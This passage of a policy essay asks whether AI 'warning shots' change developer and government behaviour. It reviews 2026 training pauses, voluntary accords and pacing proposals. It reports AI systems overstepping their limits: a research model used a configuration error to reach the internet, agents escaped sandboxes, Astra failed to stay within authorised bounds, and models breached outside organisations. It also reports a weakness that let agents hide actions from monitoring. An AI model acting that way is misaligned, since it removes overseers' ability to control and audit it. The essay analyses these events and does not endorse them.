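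*Will there be warning shots?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book calling for a halt to advanced AI, adds that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. Survivable disasters would come from weaker systems, and developers could blame them on misuse or on the AI's lack of intelligence. The site points out that Covid didn't lead to a global ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though many people suspected a laboratory leak. But it also notes that the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to the invasion of a largely unrelated country, because some officials already wanted to invade. A shock may therefore lead to whichever policy has influential supporters at the time.

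Both sources conclude that governments shouldn't wait for a clearer warning. That is good advice for anyone who thinks the danger is already well established, but it doesn't show that smaller warnings have no effect. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was sudden, and nobody doubted that AI was responsible, but it did little visible harm to the public. This makes it a useful test of whether AI companies and governments respond to a warning when no disaster has occurred.

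### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI responded within weeks. In August, it paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

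New evidence contributed to this pause. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* links it to the July attack and to early evidence about Astra's cyber capabilities. OpenAI also mentions rapid progress in its internal research. It says it wanted to take the time needed to meet its own standards, which suggests that the length of the pause depended on the work rather than on a rule written beforehand.

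OpenAI later described the pause as acting on its commitment to slow or stop development whenever continuing would pose an unacceptable risk. That commitment doesn't specify what counts as unacceptable, so almost any decision could be consistent with it. It is also hard to tell whether OpenAI was responding to new evidence or to outside pressure, because the same attack produced both. The victim was another company, so OpenAI could hardly have treated the matter as private.

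A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed those flaws. This is a case of learning by waiting, because the company found dangers without releasing anything.

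The evidence for the repairs comes mostly from OpenAI itself. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found several further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The company decided for itself when it had done enough, as it had with the release of Astra.

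Other decisions in these months seem to have followed new evidence. Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks after its own models breached outside organisations during tests. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. A press report can't establish whether a written rule required the decision or managers were worried about their public reputation.

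These pauses show that a developer will sometimes slow down alone, which a simple race model might not predict. But the pauses sacrificed little progress. If time horizons double every four months, a two-week pause loses about a ninth of a doubling even if it stops all progress, and these pauses stopped only part of the work. Developers also have selfish reasons to prevent an agent from escaping during training, since an escape could bring lawsuits and embarrassment. A company that will pause for 11 days to repair its own security might still refuse to give up a year's lead to reduce a danger it shares with everyone else.

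### Proposals and a voluntary accord

Before the summer, some AI company leaders already favoured slowing down together. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, was open to a pause if every competitor joined, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but said "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

In September, Amodei publicly proposed "pacing the frontier", which means slowing capability development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools pacing would require. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established companies.

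The July attack may have made the proposal more urgent or easier to defend in public, but it can't explain a preference that Hassabis and Amodei had already expressed in January. Their support is weak evidence about what they would do. A company that wants a pause only if everyone joins, or that expects the talks to fail, can safely endorse one while no agreement exists.

The American government's response put no limit on speed. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) by the law firm Crowell & Moring. In June, apparently in response to cybersecurity risks, he had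 ordered a voluntary system in which the government would examine advanced models before their release. The firm sees the accord as a move from that order towards lighter regulation, at a time of growing concern about safety.

The accord was therefore a response to political pressure at least as much as to evidence. Concern about AI may explain why the government acted, but not why it chose a light approach. The accord also did not follow from a rule linking a particular finding to a particular restriction.

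Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and that each company still has as much to gain from speed. Its audits could make development safer, but in Gan's model, even requiring every laboratory to put 25 percent of its computing power into safety research would lower the risk only from 75 to 54 percent if the laboratories kept racing. These figures depend on the contest Gan assumes, but his basic point doesn't. An auditor can check whether a company follows its safety procedures without giving it any reason to slow down.

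California added legal pressure in November by suing OpenAI, and since October the government has started to put the accord into practice. Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. On 3 December, officials met the signatories and agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies are to have an internal safety team and an external auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then. Even the December deadline comes more than five months after the attack on Hugging Face. If the length of the tasks AI systems can handle doubles every four months, the new auditors will begin with systems that can handle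 tasks about two and a half times as long as those in July could.
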